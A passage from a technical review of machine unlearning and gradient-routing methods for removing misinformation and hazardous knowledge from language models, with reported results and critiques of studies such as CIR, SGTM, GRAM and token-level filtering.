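Fore and colleagues suggest that unlearning worked because the model could draw on what it had learned about climate in pretraining. Most real misinformation enters a model during pretraining, along with the true material, so their explanation gives little reason to expect unlearning to work as well on it.

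### Generic answers, softer penalties and scrambled activations

Other methods change what the model learns to do with the forget set. Eldan and Russinovich trained a model to forget Harry Potter by giving it generic continuations, which would suit any story, in place of the real ones. If g is the generic answer, training minimises

−(average of log p(g|q) on the forget set)

The real answer becomes less probable only because the generic one becomes more probable. This loss can't fall below zero, so the method is gentler than gradient ascent, but it doesn't act directly on the stored fact.

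Negative preference optimisation (NPO) is a softer form of gradient ascent. If p₀ is the original model's probability for an answer, its loss for that answer is

(2/β) · log(1 + (p/p₀)^β)

where β is a constant. At first it pushes the answer's probability down as hard as gradient ascent does, but the push fades as the answer becomes improbable. With β = 1, it has dropped to a fifth of its initial strength by the time p is a ninth of p₀. Researchers often add a retain term to this loss as well.

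Representation misdirection (RMU) acts on activations instead of answers. Let h(x) be the activation at a chosen layer of the model in training, h₀(x) the activation in the original model, r a fixed random direction of length one, and c a constant. RMU minimises

(average of |h(x) − c·r|² on forget texts) + α · (average of |h(x) − h₀(x)|² on retain texts)

The first term drives activations on the forget texts towards a meaningless vector, and the second keeps activations on the retain texts where they were. These aims conflict when the texts begin with the same words. As with ROME's edits, "Vaccines cause autism" and "Vaccines prevent measles" share one activation at "Vaccines". If the two sentences made up the whole data, the best compromise at that token would be

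h = (c·r + α·h₀) / (1 + α)

A large α leaves the word's activations almost unchanged, while a small one scrambles them in the true sentence too. RMU can separate the true sentence from the false one only at later tokens.

### What forget and retain scores leave out

Unlearning studies usually report one score for the forget set and one for the retain set or a general benchmark. Neither has to include the knowledge most at risk. Let A be the loss on an adjacent set, preserved data close in topic to what is unlearned, and let F and R be the forget and retain losses as before. A small step of size η that raises F and lowers R changes A by roughly

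η(∇F·∇A − λ∇R·∇A)

If the retain set consists of general web text, its gradient may overlap very little with the gradient for medical facts about vaccines. The second product is then close to zero, and the retain term barely protects those facts. The forget and retain scores can both be excellent while A rises.

Averaging also hides damage. If 1 per cent of a benchmark's questions concern vaccination and the model fails half of them after unlearning, its total score falls by at most half a percentage point, which most researchers would dismiss as noise. *PreUnlearn* (Su, Shah and Le, 2026) cites work by Ko and colleagues in which standard benchmark scores stayed high although unlearning had substantially corrupted other knowledge.

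### Why forgetting Paris affects Madrid

Sondej and Yang (2025) report in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* that unlearning "The capital of France is Paris" also unlearns "The capital of Spain is Madrid" "84% as strongly". Unlearning can make "Paris" less probable in the first sentence by removing the fact, but also by weakening the model's handling of the word "capital" or of the rule that an answer follows "is".

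Sondej and Yang computed the change to the model's weights that would unlearn each fact. The 84 per cent is the cosine between the two changes (0.84), not a measured loss of recall. For a small step in the Paris direction, the effect on the Madrid fact relative to the Paris fact is this cosine multiplied by the ratio of the two gradients' lengths. So "84% as strongly" is accurate only if the gradients are about equally long. The model was also small, with 1 billion parameters.

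The same measure gave about 10 per cent for unrelated facts, such as that salt contains sodium. It gave 54 per cent for the Paris fact in German, 48 in Spanish, 16 in Russian and 4 in Portuguese. By this measure, unlearning in English affects a different fact in English more than it affects the same fact in German.

False sentences, however, were barely affected. The cosine is symmetric, so unlearning one of them should barely affect the Paris fact either, at least at first. That would be encouraging for removing misinformation, but the model presumably didn't accept those sentences, and a false claim it has learned as fact may share much more with true ones.

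The proposed remedy follows from how training computes updates. For one token and one weight matrix, the update is the product of the incoming activation a and the gradient g at the matrix's output. The similarity between two such updates is therefore

cos(a₁, a₂) × cos(g₁, g₂)

Suppose that m, s and t are perpendicular unit vectors, and that the activations for Paris and Madrid are 3m + s and 3m + t. Their cosine is 9/10 because they share m. Without m, both the cosine and the similarity between the updates are zero. Sondej and Yang's method, CIR, finds such shared parts by averaging the activations over many texts and locating the directions along which they vary most. It removes these parts from the activations and does the same for the gradients. It then computes the update from what remains, so the model itself keeps the shared directions.

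The CIR trial used Llama 3.1 8B and questions about hazardous biology and cybersecurity. After unlearning, the model was retrained on other hazardous facts to see whether the forgotten ones came back. After this retraining, the drop in accuracy with CIR was 80 times as large as with the best rival method on biology, and 30 times as large on cybersecurity. These ratios are less impressive than they sound, because the rival had so little effect. Accuracy on four-option questions can fall by at most 75 points before it reaches the level of guessing, so the rival must have lowered biology accuracy by less than one point.

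CIR also stopped as soon as the loss on Wikipedia text had risen by 0.1 per cent, while the other methods were allowed a rise of up to 3 per cent. But loss on Wikipedia text is a broad measure, so it would show little about the model's knowledge of harmless biology close to the dangerous facts.

Applying CIR to one false claim would require carefully choosing the texts that define what is shared. Sondej and Yang got the best results by using the forget set itself, which contained many different facts. If every text in that set asserted that vaccines cause autism, the claim would be part of what the texts share, and CIR would protect it. True sentences about vaccines and autism would probably be a better choice.

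### How far the damage spreads

Su and colleagues measured how damage changes with distance in topic. They grouped Wikipedia passages into ten subjects and built 100 forget sets of 50 passages each. They unlearned each set separately and compared the model's perplexity before and after. They also wrote multiple-choice questions about the passages to test Llama 3.1 8B under gradient ascent without a retain term.

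| Passages | Average perplexity after unlearning, relative to before | Drop in accuracy on questions |
|---|---|---|
| Forget set | 5.20 times | 9.3 points |
| Same subject | 3.80 times | 3.6 points |
| Other subjects | 2.42 times | 2.9 points |

The question test used a slightly different sample, with similar perplexity ratios. Damage fell with distance in all six combinations of model and method, but on Llama it was still large for unrelated subjects. NPO and a third method, UNDIAL, raised perplexity by at most 65 per cent even on the forget set. They caused less damage partly because they removed much less of the target knowledge.

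To compare such runs fairly, Su and colleagues divide the damage by the forgetting:

log(perplexity ratio on other passages) / log(perplexity ratio on the forget set)

A ratio of 0 means the model forgot only the target, and a ratio of 1 means it forgot the other passages just as much. The averages in the table give ratios of about 0.81 for passages on the same subject and 0.54 for passages on other subjects.

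They then tried to predict this ratio before any unlearning, from features such as the passages' length and vocabulary and the distance between the two sets in a separate sentence-embedding model. That distance was the strongest predictor. The best rank correlation between predicted and actual damage was 0.93 for gradient ascent, but a later comparison under what should be the same test gives 0.54 for gradient ascent on Llama. The two figures are hard to reconcile, but even the lower one would be useful for deciding which sets to check first.

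A developer could use such a predictor to find subjects at risk, but it would be less useful for a single claim. "Vaccines cause autism" and "Vaccines do not cause autism" lie close together in most sentence embeddings, so the predictor would presumably rate the denial as at high risk of damage if the claim were unlearned. It doesn't use the activations of the model being edited, so it couldn't detect whether that model separates the two sentences.

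### Well-connected facts

Unlearning methods mostly delete facts directly and ignore how those facts connect to other knowledge, according to *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025). Shah, Hu and Le (2026), in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, tested whether those connections affect which facts come back after deletion. They call the connections entanglement, but they measure how often people and things appear together in texts, not whether a model represents them with shared activations or parameters.

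They built one network from the Harry Potter books and another from Wikipedia articles on US senators, linking names that appear together. Each question then received the score

sum of (times a name appears in the question × 0.85^steps)

where "steps" is the distance in the network from that name to the nearest prominent one. A question that mentions Harry once and a minor character two steps away scores 1 + 0.72, or 1.72. The score therefore grows with the number of names in the question as well as with how central they are.

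Before unlearning, models of 2.7 to 13 billion parameters answered high-scoring questions correctly more often, with correlations averaging between 0.39 and 0.51. After training on generic answers, the correlations fell to between 0.16 and 0.33. After gradient ascent with a penalty for changing the model's predictions on retained texts, they turned negative, at −0.14 to −0.25. Shah and colleagues suggest that well-connected facts share parameters with many others in the forget set, so gradient ascent changes those parameters repeatedly, while training on generic answers leaves the model's internal means of retrieving the facts intact.

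To test for cause and effect, they reworded questions to raise or lower the score. After generic-answer training, raising the score increased the share of correct answers from 0.11 to 0.69, and lowering it cut the share from 0.74 to 0.12. After gradient ascent, raising the score cut the share from 0.13 to 0.04, and lowering it increased the share from 0.37 to 0.62. These directions follow their text. The row labels in their table could suggest the opposite edits, but the text fits better because low-scoring questions should start with few correct answers after generic-answer training.

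The causal conclusion is still doubtful. Before rewording, the high-scoring questions had more correct answers after gradient ascent (0.37 compared with 0.13), which conflicts with the negative correlation. The rewording also replaced phrases such as "the legislation" with the name of a specific bill, which can give the model a clue. The experiment changed how the question cued the fact but left the fact's place in the model unchanged.

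The study measured leaks of forgotten facts but not harm to retained ones. If the shared-parameter explanation is right, though, retained facts that use the same parameters should also be harmed. After gradient ascent, higher-scoring questions were also more likely to get fabricated answers, so trying to remove one falsehood could produce others.

### Information left in the activations

A claim can also survive without appearing in any answer. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, a different paper from the one of 2025, show how this is possible. A model computes the scores of possible next tokens from its last activation h as Wh + b. Suppose that v is a direction for which Wv has the same value, k, for every token. Adding any amount s of v to the activation gives

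W(h + s·v) + b = Wh + b + s·k

Every token's score rises by the same amount, so the probabilities don't change. So information stored along v has no effect on the next token, but anyone who reads the activation can recover it.

This shows only that outputs and activations can differ in what they reveal. To find out whether they do in practice, Reisizadeh and colleagues trained a new output step at each layer on 80 per cent of the questions in the forget set, then tested it on the other 20 per cent. This step writes out an answer, unlike a linear probe that picks between options. In one case, a model unlearned with NPO gave 2004 as the year of Elton John's stag party, while the new output step at an intermediate layer gave the correct year, 2005. They found similar leaks for invented authors, news articles and hazardous biology. Training an output step on part of the forget set may also help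 it guess the rest, so its scores need to be compared with those of a model that never saw the material.

RMU looked more effective on the usual tests than it did when judged by the model's written answers. On hazardous biology, it reduced multiple-choice accuracy to 31.2 per cent, compared with 42.5 per cent for NPO, and earlier linear probes found little information in the model's activations. The written answers revealed substantially more, which is another sign that linear probes can miss knowledge that remains after unlearning.

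On the news articles, NPO removed only part of the targeted knowledge and damaged knowledge it was meant to keep. The score for word-for-word copying fell from 56.3 to 0.3, but the score for knowing what the articles reported fell only from 63.7 to 41.3. The score for knowledge of the articles to be retained fell too, from 55.2 to 41.8. After 75 steps of fine-tuning on a small part of the forget set, the copying score rose to 41.5.

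Reisizadeh and colleagues propose PARS, which trains the model so that even the best new output step can't recover the answers. It reduced copying after the fine-tuning attack to 26.8, but it did not make the removal more selective. Knowledge of the forgotten articles was still 40.1 before the attack, and retained knowledge was 41.7, almost the same as with NPO.

### Trading one failure for the other

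*Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) tests both failures on claims from published research. One of its three datasets contains 141 claims from 91 papers that journals retracted after 2024. Retraction doesn't make every claim in a paper false, but these claims are much closer to misinformation than claims about invented authors are.

Two sets of questions covered each claim in different formats. One set was used for unlearning, and the other tested whether the claim itself had gone. Further questions measured damage by covering claims from a similar paper that the retracted one cites, and background details in the retracted paper itself. The table shows the percentage of exactly correct answers, with MMLU scores in the last column.

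| Model and method | Questions used in unlearning | Other questions on the same claims | Claims in cited papers | Background in the same papers | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, original | 84.6 | 76.2 | 83.7 | 92.7 | 64.8 |
| Gradient difference | 67.9 | 75.4 | 85.0 | 94.5 | 64.7 |
| NPO with retain term | 33.1 | 12.8 | 66.2 | 80.5 | 51.1 |
| OLMo 3 7B, original | 87.9 | 84.6 | 87.3 | 87.9 | 58.8 |
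| Gradient difference | 44.6 | 78.5 | 86.3 | 91.8 | 58.9 |
| NPO with retain term | 62.8 | 75.1 | 68.8 | 89.3 | 55.2 |

In Llama, gradient difference spared the neighbouring knowledge but left the claims almost intact when the questions changed format. NPO suppressed the claims in both formats, but accuracy fell by 17.5 points on cited papers and nearly 14 on MMLU. Paul and colleagues conclude that unlearning mostly affects the questions it trains on and hardly transfers to others. That describes gradient difference well, but not NPO on Llama. A score of 12.8 may also mean that the model had stopped answering in the required form. In OLMo, NPO reduced accuracy on the cited papers by about twice as much as on the other questions about the target claims.

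The trade-off between the two failures can vary. With the question sets swapped, NPO on Llama again suppressed the claims in both formats, but accuracy on cited papers fell by only 3 points and accuracy on background details rose. Its MMLU score still fell by 8 points. The table also compares each method at only one setting, and running gradient difference for longer might make the model forget more and cause more damage.

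Retain scores can mislead, as the results on medical papers show. After NPO unlearning of medical claims, Llama's accuracy on cited papers rose from 63.3 to 70.2 per cent, while its MMLU score fell from 64.8 to 47.3. The retain term can use the same neighbouring questions used to measure damage, which would explain why those answers improved while other knowledge declined. A fair test needs neighbouring questions that the method has not trained on.

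*OFFSIDE* (2025) tests unlearning in models that process images and text, using transfer rumours about 80 footballers. The models had learned the rumours through fine-tuning, as in the climate trial. In one setting, a method must remove details tied to the rumour, such as a transfer fee, and keep facts such as the player's height and date of birth. Across the experiments, unlearning worked mainly through catastrophic forgetting, a general loss of learned material, and retraining easily brought the rumours back.

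*CURaTE* (2026) considers false answers to TruthfulQA. It measures success by whether the model refuses, with answers such as "I don't know", rather than by how far the new answer differs from the old one, because a model can avoid one false answer by giving another. However, this measure also counts it as a success when a model can no longer tell a parent that vaccines do not cause autism.

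## Changing the training: experiments that vary entanglement

Unlearning trials start from a finished model, so they can't show whether entanglement causes the damage to neighbouring knowledge. Testing this requires several models that learned from the same text but differ in how entangled their knowledge is. Researchers can now make such models by controlling which parameters learn from which text. The same techniques could also replace unlearning by keeping unwanted content separate from the start. The experiments cover biology, medicine, virology, Spanish and toxic language, and none tests whether false claims can be separated from true ones.

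### Sending text to chosen parameters

In ordinary training, any text can change any parameter. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, proposed multiplying the gradients by a mask that depends on the text, so that researchers can choose which part of the network learns from each text. Each value in the mask is usually 1, which lets a gradient through, or 0, which blocks it.

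Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a variant called Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM). They wanted to remove biology from a model trained on Wikipedia, so they reserved a small part of each layer for it: one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP units. A parameter θ then changes by

θ ← θ − η · m · ∇θ

where m is 0 if the current text may not update that parameter, and 1 otherwise. There are three kinds of text.

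| Text | What the model uses to predict it | What the text updates |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as biology | The whole model | The biology part only |
| Labelled as not biology | Everything except the biology part | Everything except the biology part |
| Unlabelled | The whole model | The whole model |

After training, the researchers set the biology part to zero. The second kind of text had trained the rest of the network to work without that part. In the Wikipedia experiment, they labelled every article that Wikipedia's own classifier put under biology as biology. They labelled a random 10 per cent of the other articles as non-biology and left the rest unlabelled.

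The original method blocks gradients at the activations instead of the parameters. This also stops them from flowing back to earlier layers, which distorts the updates the researchers want to keep.

### How unlabelled text is absorbed

Labelling always misses some relevant text. An article filed under medicine may explain how a virus enters a cell, and because it isn't labelled as biology, training on it can store that knowledge anywhere in the model. Cloud and colleagues conjectured that the biology part would still learn most of it, an effect they call absorption.

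A simplified example shows why this could happen. Suppose the biology part contributes f to a prediction, the rest of the model contributes r, and the correct total is 1. The error is 1 − f − r, and training on unlabelled text raises f and r equally until the error is 0. If both start at 0, each ends at 0.5, and deleting the biology part removes half of the knowledge. But if labelled text has already raised f to 0.9 while r is still 0, f ends at 0.95 and r at 0.05, so the deletion removes 95 per cent.

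Shilov and colleagues looked for absorption in a 64-million-parameter model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the language to remove. Without any masking, Spanish text changed the model's Spanish part much more than English text did. The evidence from the rest of the model is weaker, because Spanish text changed it only slightly less than English text did. They suspect the direction of the updates matters as well as their size.

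They also measured how much Spanish leaked into the rest of the model. When a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, was unlabelled, the model with its Spanish part removed predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 Spanish tokens, a leakage of about 0.7 per cent. A model trained after filtering out only the labelled Spanish would have learned from all 144 million unlabelled tokens. Leakage also fell as the models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters. Spanish is easy to separate from English, however, because the two share few words, whereas a false claim shares nearly all its words with its denial.

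### Removing biology from a Wikipedia model

Shilov and colleagues compared SGTM with two filters on the Wikipedia model, which had 254 million parameters. One filter removed the biology articles before training, and the other also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. They expressed the results as a compute penalty. A penalty of 38 per cent means that an ordinary model would have reached the same loss with 38 per cent less training.

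| Method | Biology | Related subjects | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGTM | 99% | 38% | 5% |
| Filter out biology | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Filter out biology and related subjects | 96% | 67% | −15% |

The negative penalties arise because the filtered models spent the saved training time on more general text.

SGTM removed the most biology knowledge, but it harmed performance on related subjects far more than the narrow filter did. Some of that loss may be unavoidable, since much of medicine is biology, and these scores can't separate the unavoidable loss from damage to knowledge unrelated to biology. The removal was hard to reverse. Fine-tuning took 350 steps to restore biology knowledge to an ordinary model's level, about the same as for the filtered models, while a model unlearned with RMU needed only 50.

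### Six models with different entanglement

In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt instead used SGTM to produce models that differed in how separately they represented biology. They trained six models of the same size on the same Wikipedia text. One had ordinary training throughout, four switched to SGTM for the last 20, 40, 60 or 80 per cent of their training, and one used SGTM from the start. The researchers left the biology part in place afterwards, so all six models were complete and they could apply ordinary unlearning methods to each.

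The forget set contained biology articles, the adjacent set articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment, and the retain set all other articles. To measure how entangled two sets were, the researchers sampled 1,024 texts from them, averaged each text's final-layer activations over its tokens, and scaled the result to length one. They then compared the two sets of vectors in three ways.

The Variance Entanglement Score compares the spread within each cloud with the distance between the clouds, so a lower score means less entanglement. The second measure, maximum mean discrepancy, is

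MMD² = average k(a, a′) + average k(b, b′) − 2 · average k(a, b)

Here a and a′ are points from one cloud, b and b′ are points from the other, and k is a similarity that shrinks with distance. The result is near zero when the clouds coincide and grows as they separate. The third, the sliced Wasserstein distance, projects both clouds onto a random line, pairs the points in order and averages the squared gaps, then repeats this for 512 lines.

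All three measures showed biology separating from the retain set as the share of SGTM training grew, with the largest jump between 40 and 60 per cent. Biology also separated from the adjacent set, by about two-thirds as much. The adjacent and retain sets separated from each other a quarter to a third as much as biology and the retain set did, even though SGTM treats them identically. Wybitul and colleagues attribute this last separation to absorption, because medical and chemical articles contain some unlabelled biology.

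They then applied three unlearning methods to each model. Weighted gradient ascent (WGA) raises the loss on the forget set, especially for tokens the model predicts confidently, while training on the retain set. Weight divergence regularisation (WDR) trains only on the retain set and pushes the parameters away from their original values, so knowledge that the retained texts don't refresh should decay. The third method, RMU, scrambles activations on the forget texts. They tested four to six settings per method, each with five random seeds, and never trained on the adjacent set.

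The table compares the ordinary model with the models that used SGTM for at least 60 per cent of their training. In each case unlearning had raised the loss on biology by 0.4, so the model typically gave the correct token about a third less probability than before.

| Method | Damage to retained knowledge | Damage to adjacent knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| WGA | About 4 times lower | About 4 times lower |
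| WDR | About 1.3 times lower, with overlapping errors | Lower, with overlapping errors |
| RMU | About 4 times lower | No clear order |

RMU did very little damage to any of the models, roughly a hundredth of what WDR did, so its fourfold difference is between very small numbers. For the same reason, its adjacent result may only mean that the damage was too small to rank the models by. WGA gives the clearest evidence, where the models fell into the same two groups as they did on the entanglement measures. This result is also the most relevant to misinformation, because the protection extended to neighbouring subjects that the method had done nothing to preserve.

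### What else the training may have changed

Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that they could not change entanglement alone. They held the data and the unlearning methods fixed, but SGTM may have altered other properties of the models. Localisation is an obvious candidate, because SGTM concentrates biology knowledge in a few parameters as well as separating the activations for biology.

The models may also have differed in how much biology they knew. Shilov and colleagues found that a model trained entirely with SGTM had a compute penalty of 85 per cent on biology before they deleted anything. If the most separated of the six models had learned biology equally badly, they had less of it to lose. Wybitul and colleagues measured each model's losses relative to its own starting point, but a rise of 0.4 may not mean the same amount of forgetting in a model that knew less to begin with.

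Each level of SGTM also had only one model, because the random seeds varied the unlearning and not the original training. Under RMU, the model with 20 per cent SGTM did about as well as the highly separated ones, which could be a quirk of that model. Still, three quite different methods all did less damage to retained knowledge in the more separated models. Entanglement explains this more plausibly than any feature of one method.

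The measures are coarse because they compare whole texts by their average activation. This works well for telling biology from geography, but a text that asserts the vaccine claim and one that rebuts it would probably have similar averages. Nobody has tested whether differences that small predict the damage from unlearning.

### When more toxic text made toxicity easier to remove

The amount of unwanted text may also affect how separately a model represents it. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, define the entanglement of a feature as

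E = the largest |v·w| over all other features

where v is the feature's direction, w is another feature's direction, and both have length one. They trained small transformers to represent 12 features in four dimensions, where at least one pair must have an absolute cosine of 0.43 or more. Features that were rare in the training data were more entangled than the others, and adding examples of them brought their entanglement down towards the average.

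Li and colleagues then trained models of about a billion parameters on a fixed amount of clean web text plus posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. The posts made up between 0 and 25 per cent of the data. Toxicity probes on the attention heads were on average about one percentage point more accurate in the 25 per cent model than in the clean one, and more heads had very accurate probes. They describe toxicity as less entangled in the models trained with 4chan posts, but they measured E only in the small models, so the better probes are indirect evidence for this claim.

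The effect on behaviour was much larger. The researchers steered the 30 most suitable attention heads away from toxicity while the model generated text. The table shows the toxicity of that text, from 0 to 100, and the loss on ordinary web text.

| Training data | Steering | Toxicity | Loss on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 41.4 | 2.60 |
| Clean | Weak | 36.3 | 2.63 |
| Clean | Strong | 19.8 | 2.88 |
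| 10% toxic | None | 49.5 | 2.62 |
| 10% toxic | Weak | 16.3 | 2.65 |
| 10% toxic | Strong | 2.6 | 3.23 |

Without steering, the model trained on toxic posts was more toxic than the clean model. With weak steering, it was less toxic than the strongly steered clean model and did better on ordinary text. Strong steering nearly eliminated its toxicity but damaged its general ability more than it damaged the clean model's. Once toxic text exceeded 10 per cent of the training data, adding more made the steered models somewhat more toxic again. With DPO, a common form of preference training, the toxic data reduced toxicity from 38.9 to 27.5. With ordinary fine-tuning, it reduced toxicity by less than two points.

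Li and colleagues leave other kinds of unwanted content to future work. A toy model by Ravfogel and colleagues gives some theoretical reason to expect a similar effect for falsehood. In it, tracking whether a text is true lowers the prediction loss nearly six times as much when 10 per cent of texts are false as when 1 per cent are. Training on more falsehood should therefore push a model more strongly to represent truth, provided that false statements tend to occur together.

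However, steering away from toxicity only requires the model to recognise toxic text. Steering towards truth works on a false claim only if the model already represents that claim as false, and it may represent a popular myth as true. Adding more copies of the myth could make this worse. In Krestnikov's small models, false solutions that followed a consistent rule became the preferred answer once they outnumbered the correct ones. Extra misinformation would be most likely to help if it came from sources the model could learn to distrust, but it might also teach the model false claims it would otherwise not have learned.

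### Filtering single tokens

Filtering usually removes whole documents, including their harmless parts. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medicine from training data token by token and tried to preserve biology. In one version, the model could read the medical tokens but was not trained to predict them. In the other, the researchers also replaced these tokens with a placeholder, so the model never saw them.

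They trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. With the placeholder method, the largest model used more than 7,000 times as much compute as an ordinary model needs to reach the same loss on medical text. With document filtering, it used about 30 times as much. The model with filtered tokens scored near chance on two medical exams, slightly worse than an ordinary model on biology, and about the same on other subjects. To regain ordinary performance on medical text, it needed 13 times as much fine-tuning data as a model made to unlearn medicine with RMU.

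Rathi and Radford made the labels with sparse autoencoders. They selected about 600 features with medical descriptions and marked tokens that strongly activated at least two of them, along with neighbouring tokens that activated at least one. They then used these labels to train a classifier that takes less compute to run. It uses the text on both sides of a token, because a word like "virus" can belong to medicine or to computer security. Even a small increase in labelling errors made filtering much less effective. They could compensate by filtering more aggressively, but this also removed more harmless text.

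A model that has never learned medicine can still be trained to refuse medical questions. When Rathi and Radford trained the models to do this, the model with medical tokens removed refused medical questions about twice as often as the ordinary model, without refusing noticeably more of the other questions. They suggest that it had learned to tell familiar tokens from unfamiliar ones. This fits with how probes on the filtered models struggled to separate neurology from infectious disease, since both were unfamiliar.

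That mechanism would not work for the vaccine claim, because every word in it also appears in true sentences. Rathi and Radford make the same point about toxicity, where a model trained on filtered data has seen the words but not their toxic use.

### Modules that a developer can switch off

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended gradient routing to several subjects at once. Their method, GRAM, adds a small module for each subject to every MLP layer, whose output becomes

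output = E₁(h) + m₂E₂(h) + … + mₙEₙ(h)

where h is the layer's input, E₁ is the main MLP and the other terms are the modules. Each m is 1 if its module is on and 0 if it is off. Text on a subject always updates that subject's module, but it updates the rest of the model only some of the time (half the time in the main experiment). During training on general text, a random module is sometimes on as well, so that the model works with or without it.

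In a test on children's stories, deleting a topic's module had nearly the same effect as never training on that topic. The researchers then trained an 800-million-parameter model on 16 billion general tokens and about 40 million tokens on each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. GRAM again worked nearly as well as filtering the training data, and the removed knowledge was about as hard to restore by fine-tuning. However, the fine-tuning used only about half a million tokens, and Roland and colleagues expect that with more tokens, even filtered models would learn some of the knowledge.

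The results held for models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters, a much larger scale than in the SGTM experiments. With the module off, larger models fell further behind ordinary models of the same size on virology, but they still performed better on it than smaller models did.

GRAM outperformed filtering when Roland and colleagues removed half of the labels. They trained on the unlabelled text with every module on, and the relevant module learned much more from it than the others did. Shilov and colleagues found the same absorption.

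### Training on falsehoods labelled as false

A developer could teach a model to reject false claims instead of keeping them out of it. Raza and colleagues trained models to do this using false claims paired with corrections, and varied the number of examples. A Mistral model rejected 47.5 per cent of new false claims when its fine-tuning data contained no labelled falsehoods, 79.0 per cent when they made up 5 per cent of the data, and 85.0 per cent when they made up 20 per cent. Using 20 per cent also lowered the model's MMLU score from 58.4 to 55.2, so the researchers recommend between 5 and 10 per cent.

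Raza and colleagues argue that misinformation has recognisable language patterns, such as invented citations and questions that presuppose something false, and that models can learn to reject these patterns even in new claims. The approach could therefore help with claims that no fact-checker has yet examined, but true statements sometimes contain the same patterns. Raza and colleagues warn that a heavily trained model might refuse to discuss vaccines at all, but they don't report how often their models rejected true claims.

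Their success contrasts with the results of Slocum and colleagues and Penman, where labels on false documents did little to prevent belief. The results probably differ because the models had to predict different text. When the false claim is part of the question, as is usual in this kind of fine-tuning, the model has to predict only the correction.

Experiments with toxic text suggest that labels can have uneven effects in pretraining too. Li and colleagues tested a method that puts a sentence before each post to label it as toxic or non-toxic, then asks the model for a non-toxic post. This reduced toxicity from 41.4 to 19.0 on one set of prompts but only from 31.2 to 30.1 on another.

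Raza and colleagues tested only the models' answers, so it is unclear whether the training made false claims less entangled with true ones. But the method doesn't require the two to be separate, because the model keeps what it knows about a false claim.

### Why truth is harder to label than biology

Routing and filtering both depend on labels, and even topic labels are imperfect. Shilov and colleagues cite a classifier for hazardous biology that catches 98 per cent of the hazardous text, but more than half of what it flags is harmless. Labels for truth would be harder to assign, because the same topic includes both true and false claims. An article that promotes the vaccine claim and one that debunks it are both about vaccines, and the second probably quotes the first. Labelling single tokens doesn't solve the problem, since no word in "Vaccines cause autism" is false on its own. The label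 would have to apply to a whole claim and depend on whether the writer asserts it.

People also disagree about truth labels, and the labels change over time. A developer who trusted leading journals would have labelled the 1998 *Lancet* paper reliable until its retraction in 2010. Routing happens during training, so correcting the label later would not move what the model had already learned. Other labels mix truth with opinion, like those in the climate dataset that Fore and colleagues relabelled. A post that misleads by combining true statements may also contain no false sentence to label.

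Absorption could compensate for some missing labels, but the tests so far removed labels at random. Errors in labelling misinformation would probably follow a pattern. For example, a classifier that recognised misinformation by its angry style would consistently miss false claims written like medical papers. The module might then learn the angry style while the rest of the model learned the false claims. Roland and colleagues list non-random label errors as an open question.

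None of these studies routes or filters text by whether it is true. Penman's Goggles come closest. They edit gradients so that a model learns marked content as fiction, which changes how the model treats the content but doesn't assign it to a separate part of the network.

If a developer routed false claims to a module, absorption could also affect the rebuttals. Once the module had learned to predict "autism" after "vaccines cause", it would also help predict that word in articles that debunk the claim. The rest of the model would then learn less about the claim from those articles, and might be worse at recognising and answering it after the developer deleted the module. SGTM suggests a remedy, which is to label the rebuttals as text to keep. The module is then off when the model trains on them, so the rest of the model has to learn them by itself. The developer would therefore need to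 find and label the rebuttals as carefully as the false claims.
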